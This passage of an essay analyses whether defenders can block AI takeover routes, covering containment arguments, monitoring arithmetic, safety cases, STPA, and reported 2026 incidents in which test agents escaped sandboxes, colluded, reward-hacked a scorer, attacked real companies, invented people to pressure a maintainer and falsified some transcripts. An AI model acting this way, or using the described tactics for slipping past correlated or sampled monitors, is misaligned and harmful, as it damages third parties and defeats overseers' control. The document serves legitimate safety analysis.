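Barak and Edelman can reasonably answer that short-term tasks are also where the defenders' tools are strongest. An AI that can find weaknesses in software can find them for the people who want to fix them. But this answer depends on the defenders having tools as good as the attacker's, using them in time, and facing a kind of attack that such tools can stop. It no longer depends on chaos. Software may favour the defender, since people can sometimes prove that a program is secure, but there is no similar way to guarantee that a person won't fall for a trick. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, and point out how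 hard it is to talk a dog out of a bone, but dog owners do get the bone away, usually by offering something better.

The answer also requires the defenders' AIs to be on the defenders' side. According to the essay, short-term systems "cannot by design have any long-term goals", and so would have no reason to join a takeover. Because this is a claim about the AIs' goals, Barak and Edelman's argument still depends on alignment, though in a more modest form. People need many AIs that have no goals beyond their current task.

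### How Barak's view has moved

Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, has since written several essays on AI safety without Edelman. He still thinks the outcome depends on who has more power, but he now says much more about alignment and hardly mentions chaos.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025) argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, because the damage it can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. The essay's example is North Korea, which is poor and isolated today but could perhaps have ruled the world two hundred years ago with its present weapons. The essay accepts that "we'd be doomed" if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity, but expects there to be many.

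As a rough simplification, he measures intelligence in computing power. If attackers have an amount A and defenders have D, and each unit is worth a to the attackers and d to the defenders, then the defenders have the upper hand when

dD > aA, or D/A > a/d

If AI helps attackers three times as much as it helps defenders, the defenders need more than three times the computing power. Barak claims only that this ratio is finite, and that the difficulty of very large attacks probably rises faster than their size, since killing a thousand people at once is harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. He also doubts that attackers usually lack intelligence. He suggests that better calculation might have deterred the planners of Pearl Harbor, since the attack didn't get them what they wanted.

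Barak also ranks detection above prevention. He recalls a colleague's remark that alarms, not locks, keep burglars out of houses. Someone trying to get a dangerous answer from an AI that refuses to give it needs to succeed only once, but if somebody is watching, they have to escape notice on every attempt. Barak is mainly thinking of people who misuse AI, though the same reasoning applies to an AI that needs many steps to take over.

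*Machines of Faithful Obedience* (June 2025) sets out two conditions for coping with "bad AIs". The great majority of the computing power that runs AIs must go to systems that faithfully obey responsible people, and those people must do the work to give defence an advantage over attack. The essay expresses the belief that researchers can solve the technical side of alignment, but acknowledges that it does not defend this belief. Its main concern is partial success, in which AIs seem reliable enough for companies to use widely and their faults come to light too late.

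Barak's conditions describe a world in which most superintelligences are already aligned and keep the others in check. They don't include a method for containing a superintelligence. In 2022 he and Edelman had argued that researchers were so focused on alignment that they neglected prevention, but by 2025 his defence against unaligned AIs depended on having aligned ones.

He is more worried in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026). He writes that capabilities are still improving exponentially, and that alignment is improving too, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes. Models still behave dishonestly and find ways to earn their rewards without doing the task properly. He describes improving alignment as the main focus of his technical research.

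He thinks models have not shown very significant scheming or collusion, so people can use one model to monitor another. He calls this perhaps the most important good news so far and wants researchers to keep checking it, because if models did begin to scheme, it would become hard even to measure how aligned they were. His observation covers models up to early 2026 and may not hold for later ones. He is gloomiest about governments and institutions, which he thinks are not ready for AI and show no sign of getting ready. That is bad for an approach that counts on society to strengthen its defences.

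### Where Carlsmith expects limits to stop working

Carlsmith concludes that limiting a model's options is most promising for systems that are not yet superintelligent. People may be able to rely on it heavily for a while, but he thinks they should eventually rely instead on a mature science of AI motives, which a superintelligence will probably require.

Carlsmith starts from the superhuman strategies that people could not think of or recognise. To stop a superintelligence from using them, defenders would need superhuman help to anticipate the attacks or spot them as they happened. They could ask AIs they had good reason to trust, if any were capable enough. Otherwise they would have to ask untrusted ones, which might side with the system they were supposed to be guarding against. Carlsmith calls that "extremely dicey", and he is sceptical of any safety plan that relies only on limiting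 what a superintelligence can do.

Weaker models are easier to defend against because they have fewer such strategies. If people could recognise every plan that a model was able to carry out, this problem would disappear, though overseers might still be too few or too slow to act on what they saw. Carlsmith doesn't assume that this will be true of early models, because a model with uneven abilities might be mediocre overall and still do something in its best field that no human reviewer would recognise as dangerous.

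He recommends that developers do both kinds of work as fully as possible. They should try to give an AI aims that would keep it from taking over even if it had the chance, and also try to deny it the chance in case they got its aims wrong.

Yudkowsky would agree with much of this when it comes to superintelligence. Barak writes that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, which sounds much further from Yudkowsky's view, but he too would want most other superintelligences to be aligned. None of them thinks people could safely run a misaligned superintelligence just by blocking the takeover routes people had listed.

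They disagree much more about the period before that. Carlsmith thinks people could safely get a great deal of work out of models they don't trust, including research to help prepare for stronger ones. Yudkowsky expects that period to be too short, and he expects any model weak enough to contain to be too weak to change what happens next.

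## Whether a defence needs a complete list of routes

A defender who could show that nothing an AI is able to do leads to a takeover would not need a list of takeover routes. *Bounding* an agent in this way means showing that every move open to it stays within some limit, which does not require predicting which move it will make. The case for futility starts from Vinge's principle, that nobody can predict a smarter agent's exact moves, and concludes that defenders cannot close off its routes to power. That conclusion also requires showing that defenders cannot bound the agent.

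### A bishop stays on its colour

Nobody can reliably predict Stockfish's next move, but everyone who knows the rules of chess knows that its bishop will stay on squares of one colour. The proof is short. Number the columns and rows of the board from 1 to 8. A square is dark if its column and row numbers add up to an even number, and light if they add up to an odd one. A bishop that moves k squares changes its column number by k and its row number by k, each either up or down, so the sum changes by

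−2k, 0 or +2k

All of these are even, so a bishop that starts on a dark square can only reach dark squares. The proof covers every legal game, including those with moves no human would find, so it holds against a perfect player as well as a beginner.

The summary of Arbital's entry on cognitive uncontainability has a similar example. A novice playing a very strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, so the program is cognitively uncontainable within chess. It is easily containable in the wider world, though, because the novice knows it won't reach out and upset the board.

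Yampolskiy gives "cognitive uncontainability" as another name for unpredictability, and cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, as closely related. According to the theorem, no single method can decide for every program whether it will show some particular non-trivial behaviour. But people can prove things about one particular program, or run only programs they can prove things about. Nobody has a proof of how a large language model will behave in the world, so for today's AI the bounds have to come mostly from what the model can do and what it can reach.

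### Leaving the board

The bishop proof depends on the rules of chess holding without exception. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky contrasts the chess that people actually play with "logical" chess, a thought experiment in which the universe contains only the board and two players, and the rules are laws of physics. In real chess, a player can bribe the opponent, drug them, or rearrange the pieces when they aren't looking. Rearranging the pieces can put a bishop on a square of the other colour, and the proof doesn't rule this out because it only covers legal moves.

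A takeover would happen in the real world, which is a rich domain where everything affects everything else at least slightly. Yudkowsky points out that even a pebble thrown on Earth exerts a gravitational pull on the Moon. *Rich domain* mentions a more practical case, an old experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm (a program that improves designs by trial and error) had to make a clock circuit and used its transistors to form a radio. The algorithm kept whatever worked, without trying to escape, and its solution used something the experimenters had not thought of as part of the problem.

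This is a serious reply, but it doesn't show that bounding is impossible. By definition, a domain is rich partly because people can't *easily* place absolute bounds on what happens in it. Anyone who calls the real world rich is therefore already claiming that it is hard to bound, and still has to support that claim. *real is rich*, an unfinished encyclopaedia entry on the subject, makes a fairly modest claim. It says people should give at least a one-in-three chance that they cannot cognitively contain a superintelligence whose options are more complicated than those of a system that only reports whether mathematical statements have proofs. That chance is far too high to accept when the loss would be permanent, but it is far from certainty, and it applies to superintelligences, which are probably not what defenders will face first.

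In practice, a bound on what a real AI can do holds only under certain conditions. The novice can be sure that the chess program won't knock over the board because it has no arm, but only until somebody gives it one. *Rich domain* recommends that people flag every point where they rely on an agent's options being narrow, since a smarter agent might exploit the smallest loophole in their reasoning.

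A developer who follows this advice still ends up with a list, but of their own assumptions, such as that a certain machine has no network connection or that two members of staff must approve each file transfer. This list is much easier to finish and check than one of everything a superintelligence might try. It can still have gaps, because people don't always notice what they are assuming.

### Failing to think of a plan and failing to recognise one

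Carlsmith uses "superhuman strategies" to mean plans that people could not have thought of or could not recognise in progress. Some plans fit both descriptions, but the two kinds defeat different defences.

Defenders can't deliberately block a plan in advance if no person could have come up with it. The plan will be missing from every list, and a human red team (a friendly team that plays the attacker) won't try it. But it may still be obvious once it starts. If an AI moved money out of a company's accounts by a method no accountant could have invented, an accountant could still see that the money had gone and ring the bank. Carlsmith thinks overseers have this advantage in general, because recognising a bad action in progress is substantially easier than finding and closing every opening beforehand.

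If people can't recognise the plan either, the accountant can't help, because every transaction looks ordinary until the AI has what it needs. People would then need reviewers better than themselves, and they might not have any they could trust. Defences that don't depend on recognising the plan could still work. For example, an AI without access to the accounts can't make even innocent-looking transfers.

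Overseers who could recognise a plan also have to look at it, and soon enough. In an example of Carlsmith's, an AI needs only five bad actions to escape, and overseers check one action in a thousand. The chance that they check none of the five is

0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995

or about 99.5 per cent. If the AI needed a thousand bad actions, random checks at the same rate would catch at least one of them about 63 per cent of the time, though possibly after the AI had finished.

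A list can also be incomplete because there are too many ordinary routes. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one trying to steal a painting from a museum and the other trying to protect it. The protector could have thought of any particular theft, but he realises there are far too many to block, and that most will look innocent until it is too late. The same problem would therefore arise even with an AI no cleverer than the people guarding against it. However, real museums always face this problem and still keep most of their paintings.

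### Two illustrations with numbers

How much an incomplete list is worth depends on what the attacker knows. The numbers that follow are made up to illustrate this.

Suppose there are 1,000 routes and the defenders have blocked 950 of them. They will stop 95 per cent of attacks by someone who chooses a route at random. But they will stop almost none by someone who knows the gap, because that attacker will always use one of the other 50. An attacker who doesn't know the gap, but can keep trying at random without any penalty, gets through at least once in n attempts with probability

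1 − 0.95ⁿ

which passes 50 per cent at the fourteenth attempt. If the defenders catch the attacker after the first failure, the chance stays at 5 per cent. So it matters a great deal whether an AI can find the gap without giving itself away. (No real defender could calculate the 95 per cent, because it requires a count of the routes that nobody has thought of.)

The arithmetic is different for defenders who watch for individual steps. Suppose a plan needs ten steps, and overseers have a 30 per cent chance of noticing each one, independently of the others. The whole plan goes unnoticed with probability

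0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

or about 3 per cent. These overseers are not very good, since they miss most of the steps, and they have never seen this plan on a list. They still notice something in about 97 attempts out of 100.

But if the checks all succeed or fail together, ten checks are worth no more than one, and the plan goes unnoticed 70 per cent of the time. The truth will often be somewhere in between. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the checks stand or fall together, and they are independent otherwise, the probability is

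0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.028 ≈ 0.16

This is more than five times as high as with full independence.

Checks can start to fail together for ordinary reasons. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, describe how this might happen at an AI company that uses an AI agent to write its own code. Over several months, staff grant the agent more exceptions to its permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. They also leave the review requirements unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and reduce control, so the same problems get past every check. Carlucci and colleagues call this "correlated control drift". They worked from public documents about a generic company and have not confirmed that it happens at a real one.

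A capable attacker makes independence even less likely. It will prefer a plan with few steps and choose steps that overseers tend to miss. If the overseers are copies of the same model, they may also share its weaknesses or aims.

### Shared steps

The robber guarding the museum could put an alarm on the painting itself. Thieves might get into the building in many ways, but to steal the painting they all have to take it off the wall.

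A *shared step* is something that many takeover routes require. Getting computing power outside the developer's control is a plausible example, because an AI can survive being shut down by its developer only if it runs somewhere else. Carlsmith mentions monitoring computing power worldwide as a way to look for rogue AIs. The people doing this would not need to know whether an AI had paid for its computers with stolen money or persuaded somebody to lend them.

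Blocking a shared step removes every takeover route that depends on it, including routes nobody has listed. But the defenders must be right that the routes require the step.

It can be hard to establish that every route includes the shared step. An AI that stayed on its developer's machines and gained power by misleading the people who relied on it might never need outside computers. Defenders have to work out which routes avoid the step, and a superintelligence would be looking for them too. There may be far fewer of these than routes in total, but they could include the best one for the AI.

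Dividing a route into steps also makes testing safer. Carlsmith gives the example of an escape that requires five steps. A red team can attempt each step separately, with precautions to keep success at one from enabling the whole escape. These tests show how hard the known steps are, but they can't reveal a route that uses other steps.

### Permitting only named actions

Developers can forbid certain actions and permit everything else, or they can permit certain actions and forbid everything else. Security specialists call a list of permitted actions an *allowlist*. If a developer forgets to forbid a dangerous action, the AI can take it, whereas leaving a harmless action off an allowlist means the AI has to stop and ask, which causes some delay.

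An allowlist makes the AI's situation more like a board game, where a piece can make only the moves the rules allow. *real is rich* mentions one approach to research on oracles (AIs that only answer questions) that tries to restrict a system's options so drastically that the domain itself changes.

The weakness of permitting only listed actions is that one permitted action may cover many behaviours. A company might permit a model only to write to customers, but that would also let the model lie to them. Permitted actions that are harmless separately may also be dangerous in combination.

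Someone also has to keep the list up to date. Carlucci and colleagues point out that controls such as allowlists are only as tight as the policies behind them. In public documents about AI companies, they found descriptions of these controls but not of who writes the policies, though the companies may assign this work without saying so. If nobody has the job, reviewers can approve a hundred small, sensible exceptions without noticing how much more the AI can now do.

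### Showing that a model lacks an ability

If every takeover route required a certain ability, a model without that ability could not follow any route, including unlisted ones. Arguments of this type appear in *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish three arguments a developer might use. An *inability* argument is that the model can't cause the harm. A *control* argument is that it could, but safeguards prevent it. A *trustworthiness* argument is that it could, but people have good reason to trust it not to.

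They examine an inability argument about people using AI for cyberattacks. To show that releasing the model poses no unacceptable risk of this kind, the developer has to support two claims. The first is that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, which the developer can test by trying a range of them. The second is that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, which nobody can test one by one because nobody knows what they are. So an inability argument still has to deal with unlisted routes, unless the developer can name something that even novel attacks would require.

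The developer also has to show that the model lacks the ability, but an untrusted model may deliberately do badly on a test. Carlsmith suggests using a model's training and other abilities to estimate what it should be able to do, so that a surprisingly poor result would raise suspicion.

Inability arguments become harder to make as models improve. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a safety case that builds on one from the AI company Google DeepMind. The earlier case relied on inability arguments alone, but the new one relies heavily on control. Its appendix lists *defeaters*, which are doubts that could undermine the argument. It concludes that many of them would defeat an inability argument by itself, and that there is a strong case for removing the inability part.

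### Hazards that nobody thought of

A safety case depends on its writers having identified the right hazards. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), developers have to keep looking for hazards throughout a system's life, and it is currently unclear which hazardous events developers of the most advanced AI should identify. For example, a badly specified goal might always be a hazard, or it might be one only when the system is also superintelligent and scheming.

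Other people who attack an argument will find some of what its writers missed. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving challengers from outside the company the explicit job of finding flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. The defeaters in the Google DeepMind-derived case came from reviewing the earlier list, a group brainstorm, and the drafting itself. These methods are sensible, but they still depend on somebody thinking of the problem.

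Barrett and colleagues also worked out how sure a developer has to be of each part of a safety case. They took a fragment with seven parts, assumed that all seven had to hold and that they were independent, and found that 95 per cent confidence in the whole required about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

They doubt that developers could easily reach such figures, especially for judgements about the future.

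Doubt about whether the list of hazards is complete lowers the result further. Suppose reviewers are 95 per cent confident in a case if its list is complete, but only 80 per cent confident that it is. Those figures multiply to 76 per cent. If the reviewers also think the system has a one in two chance of being safe despite any hazards they missed, that adds half of the remaining 20 per cent, for a total of 86 per cent. Safeguards that would also work against unlisted hazards increase that one in two chance, so they raise confidence even when nobody can complete the list.

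Engineers have also developed more systematic ways to search for hazards, such as *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which is already used in aviation, rail and defence. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* claims that the method can find "unknown unknowns" early in development that people previously discovered only once a system was running. STPA also allows for accidents caused by unsafe interactions between components that are all working.

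In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to an imagined company where an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness helps with research. He began with a loss the company wants to avoid, the unauthorised loss of its intellectual property. He then identified a hazard, the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the agent must not send sensitive data to outsiders.

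Next he drew a diagram of who can give which commands to whom. For each command, he asked whether it could lead to a hazard in any of these cases:

- nobody gives it
- somebody gives it, and it causes harm
- it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order
- it lasts too long or not long enough

Finally, he looked for possible causes. In one scenario, the security team would detect an attempted theft but delay the command to shut the agent down because of pressure to finish important research.

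Mylius found that problem without needing to know how the agent would steal the data. The constraint covers every method of theft, just as the rule about colours covers every move a bishop can make. The questions concern the company's own commands, which it can count. With 25 commands there are 100 questions, and a team can work through all of them. The rules of chess guarantee that a bishop stays on its colour, but a constraint on an AI is only a requirement until the company finds a way to enforce it.

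Some evidence suggests that STPA finds things that people miss. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, studied the reliability of the company's services. They identified defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But because the trial studied reliability, it provides little evidence of how the method would perform against an opponent searching for whatever the engineers had overlooked.

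STPA is thorough only about what its diagram includes. If the diagram leaves out one of the ways an AI can affect the world, none of the questions will cover it. Mylius also began with a list of 18 hazards, assuming that threat modelling had already produced it. Carlucci and colleagues, who used STPA and two related methods, expect that other analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They present their results as candidates and don't claim that the list is complete. One of the related methods assumes that everyone in the system is doing their best under imperfect conditions, and they acknowledge that an agent deliberately evading its monitors would violate this assumption.

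Nobody knows how well any of this would work for much more capable systems. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, treat safety as keeping a system within its constraints. They write that it is an open question whether their framework could apply to a superintelligence, and that there can be no evidence yet.

These methods therefore still need a kind of completeness, but mostly about the defender's own system and assumptions. Defenders can know those much better than they can know everything a smarter attacker might think of. Against a superintelligence, though, a single mistaken assumption might make the defence fail.

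### When closing some routes is enough

Defenders who leave some routes open may still deter an AI from attempting a takeover if they lower its chance of success far enough. Carlsmith writes that limiting an AI's options "isn't all or nothing", and he thinks it can affect even a superintelligence's incentives. Defenders have to make the AI's best routes less likely to succeed, since closing the tenth-best route makes no difference to an AI that was going to use the best one.

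The AI's decision depends on its estimate of its chances. If it doesn't know which routes the defenders have missed, it may hold back even though one of those routes would have worked. It may also dislike the remaining routes. For example, an AI with some aversion to lying might refuse a route that required a lot of lying, even if that route had a fair chance of success.

Closing routes helps less as the AI becomes more dominant. If it has 40 routes that are each 99 per cent likely to succeed, closing 39 of them still leaves it with a 99 per cent chance. Carlsmith expects that offering a reward for cooperation would also achieve little at that point, because the AI could easily get the reward, and more, by taking over.

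## Whether existing lists foresaw what AI systems have done

Developers, regulators and research institutes had published lists of what dangerous AI systems might do before the summer of 2026. That summer, three organisations found that AI agents they were testing had acted against real companies and people. (An *agent* is a model that works through a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) These incidents let people compare the lists with real events, though nobody has shown that any of the agents was attempting a takeover.

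A list can name the right kind of action and still be of little use to a defender. For example, guards at many museums could correctly forecast that somebody may steal a painting, but that forecast wouldn't help them decide where to stand.

### What the lists covered

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) examines three ways an AI might kill everyone: helping to bring about a nuclear war, creating and releasing pathogens, and deliberately altering the climate. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers concluded that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but thought it could still cause considerable devastation if somebody programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make the decisions.

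Extinction is a very demanding standard, since a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of 8 billion people would still leave 800,000 alive. A RAND scientist who worked on the study writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war are more real and tangible concerns than AI doom.

RAND's conclusion of "currently unlikely" doesn't cover later systems, and there may be more ways to kill everyone than the three it lists. The study also has limited bearing on takeover, because an AI could gain lasting power without killing everyone, and one that already had such power would be in no hurry to do so. Defenders mostly need to know about the first steps, while RAND's list covers the last ones.

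Anthropic's lists start at a much earlier stage. Its reports on its own models assess the risk of *sabotage*, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 covers eight pathways, which the news site SOFX lists. In four of them, the model damages AI development from the inside by doing deliberately poor safety research, sabotaging critical code, planting hidden weaknesses to help later misaligned models, or corrupting training data. In two more, it copies itself to outside servers or keeps unauthorised copies running inside the company. In the last two, it sabotages other AI developers or manipulates government decisions.

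Anthropic has admitted several weak points in these assessments. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) claimed strong reassurance about pathways that require a model to work reliably and unnoticed for a long time, but less about harm from one-off actions. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". But it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

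Webull reported that by August 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company said it had seen models take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. Its August calculation also includes a term for harm through pathways other than the eight on the list. Including this term is honest, but nobody can work out how large it should be by studying the list.

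The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It doesn't list the routes by which this could happen, and leaves companies that sign it to write their own scenarios. It names four risks, but also requires these companies to look for others and carry out open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.

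In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the Code and a new Californian law (OpenAI, 2026). The framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal models that might evade its oversight. OpenAI wrote that it expected the approach to keep evolving. Less than two months later, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release attacked another company during a test. The framework gives limited guidance on such cases because it is built mainly around deployment.

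The safety cases that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes are also about deployment, but a model can do harm before anybody deploys it. OpenAI has since moved towards asking for evidence earlier. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described work to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run would wait while the company gathered more evidence of alignment. This resembles a safety case for training a model, though it still depends on somebody knowing which evidence to gather.

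OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model it had trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring before letting people use the model again.

### Three incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It ran the tests in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and the company's other systems, and had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped the sandbox. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model was responsible for most of the activity,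 and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

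The investigation was only partly independent. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. As Fortune (2026) also reported, OpenAI limited the dates they could look at and could redact anything that was not already public. METR writes that, apart from the redactions it points out, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. The investigators had around 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings.

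OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, models broke into the systems of real organisations, three in total. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the tests. One model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data, and another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

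The third organisation was the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

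Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21 per cent), 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. The runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left behind.

In Anthropic's review, only about 1 run in 23,500 went wrong. If a model misbehaves that rarely, a developer who tries 1,000 runs will see nothing with probability

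(1 − 1/23,500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

or about 96 per cent of the time. The two rates are hard to compare, since the tests were different and AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. But they suggest that how often a model does something dangerous depends heavily on its circumstances, so a developer can test for the right behaviour and still miss it by testing in the wrong setting.

### Were these actions on the lists?

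People had written for years about most of the kinds of things the agents did. In Yudkowsky's 2022 example, an AI gets help from a person who doesn't know who is asking, and AISI's agent tried something similar with the maintainer. Uuk and colleagues included strategic deception among the properties they took from published threat models. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a service the company had provided for another purpose, much as the clock circuit in the old experiment used its transistors as a radio.

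The incidents fit Anthropic's eight pathways less well. The closest is probably the one in which a model copies itself to outside servers, but Anthropic writes that none of its models did this in the breaches it found, and AISI's agents did not try to break out of their sandbox. Hugging Face is an AI company, so an attack on it slightly resembles the pathway about sabotaging other developers, except that the agents did not appear to be trying to hinder its work. Defenders who read the list literally would have guarded the model's own files but might not have asked what could happen to outsiders if a test went wrong.

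The list is more useful to defenders who look for steps that different routes share. An AI copying itself to an outside server would need a connection to the outside world, and so did the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A developer who secured that connection to block the listed pathway would also have protected Hugging Face, even without foreseeing that attack.

Some events do seem to have surprised the people in charge. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. It now advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, which suggests that many still assumed this. AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and did not anticipate that they would use it against real people. AISI adds that goal-directed deception of this kind had been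 largely theoretical until recently. People can list a theoretical danger without designing their tests as if it could happen soon.

### What the agents were after

None of the published accounts describes an agent as wanting power for its own sake. AISI writes that its agents were fundamentally trying to complete their assigned task, and Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

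METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the agents' work. The initial explanation, which Fortune (2026) gave in July, was that the agents had broken in to steal the answers to their test. OpenAI's technical report still describes them as trying to find or steal solutions. METR had not seen that report when it published its own.

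OpenAI had accidentally given some of the agents tasks that they could not complete. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had a way to produce the right answers without doing the work. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, so they began studying the scorer and looking for ways to fool it. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face.

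It would have been very hard to foresee that an AI system would attack another company's servers because of a mistaken belief about how a test was marked. But the general motive, *reward hacking*, was familiar. A model reward hacks when it finds an unintended way to earn its reward without doing the task properly. OpenAI says that it published work on this a decade ago and that every current leading language model does it. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, treats the AISI case as an example of what he has been calling "genie behavior", presumably after the genies who grant wishes in ways the wisher didn't want.

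Part of the problem may be that people kept this motive on a different list. People knew reward hacking mainly as a training nuisance that spoiled test results. Anthropic's pathways are easier to imagine for a model with long-term plans, such as one that plants weaknesses to help its successors. An agent that attacks a real company to get a better mark fits neither description well.

The models' beliefs about their situation also mattered. Anthropic's three models had all been told that nothing around them was real, and they reacted differently as evidence to the contrary built up. Opus 4.7 realised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that possibility, then went back to believing it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026. An internal research model worked out that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.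 Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. AISI can't yet say to what extent its agents believed their scenario was fictional. In METR's investigation, by contrast, agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks but joined it anyway.

This complicates the claim that safety has to come from an AI's aims. An AI that doesn't aim to hurt anyone might still do real damage because it believes everyone it interacts with is imaginary.

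It also limits what the incidents can show about takeover. A takeover route leads to lasting power, but these agents were apparently trying to pass a test. Along the way they gained access and tried to hide evidence, as instrumental convergence predicts, since both are useful for many goals. But nobody knows whether systems like these would pursue power for longer if they had a reason to, or whether they would be good at it.

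### Who noticed

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer. On 19 July, an alert flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's own research systems, and while responding to it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already cancelled two of them in response to the break-in. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail.

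OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble. Agents first left messages for one another in May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff who responded traced the activity to one of the cybersecurity tests. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded a shared service, OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. The company took the service offline, made changes and restarted the tests on 7 July. The events that led to the attack began the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and writes that the leaders responsible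 for handling incidents didn't grasp the significance of the messages at the time.

Nobody at Anthropic noticed the earliest breach, which dates from April, for about three months. The company began looking only after OpenAI's announcement, and then identified all three incidents in about a day. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything either.

AISI was quicker. Its agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, and on the 28th its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. By then, the maintainer of the software project had rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public had become suspicious of it and opened it in a secure environment.

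Carlsmith expects people to find it easier to recognise a bad action than to block every opening beforehand, and these incidents support him. Once people looked at the incidents, they could understand every plan involved. People reacted slowly because nobody was looking, or because those who looked did not realise how serious the incident was.

However, these reports cover only the incidents that somebody found, so they would not include anything an agent did that no human reviewer could recognise as harmful. METR adds that its data left out a small part of the activity connected with the attack, and that agents had falsified some details in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. All the falsifications it saw were small.

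### The precautions that people left out

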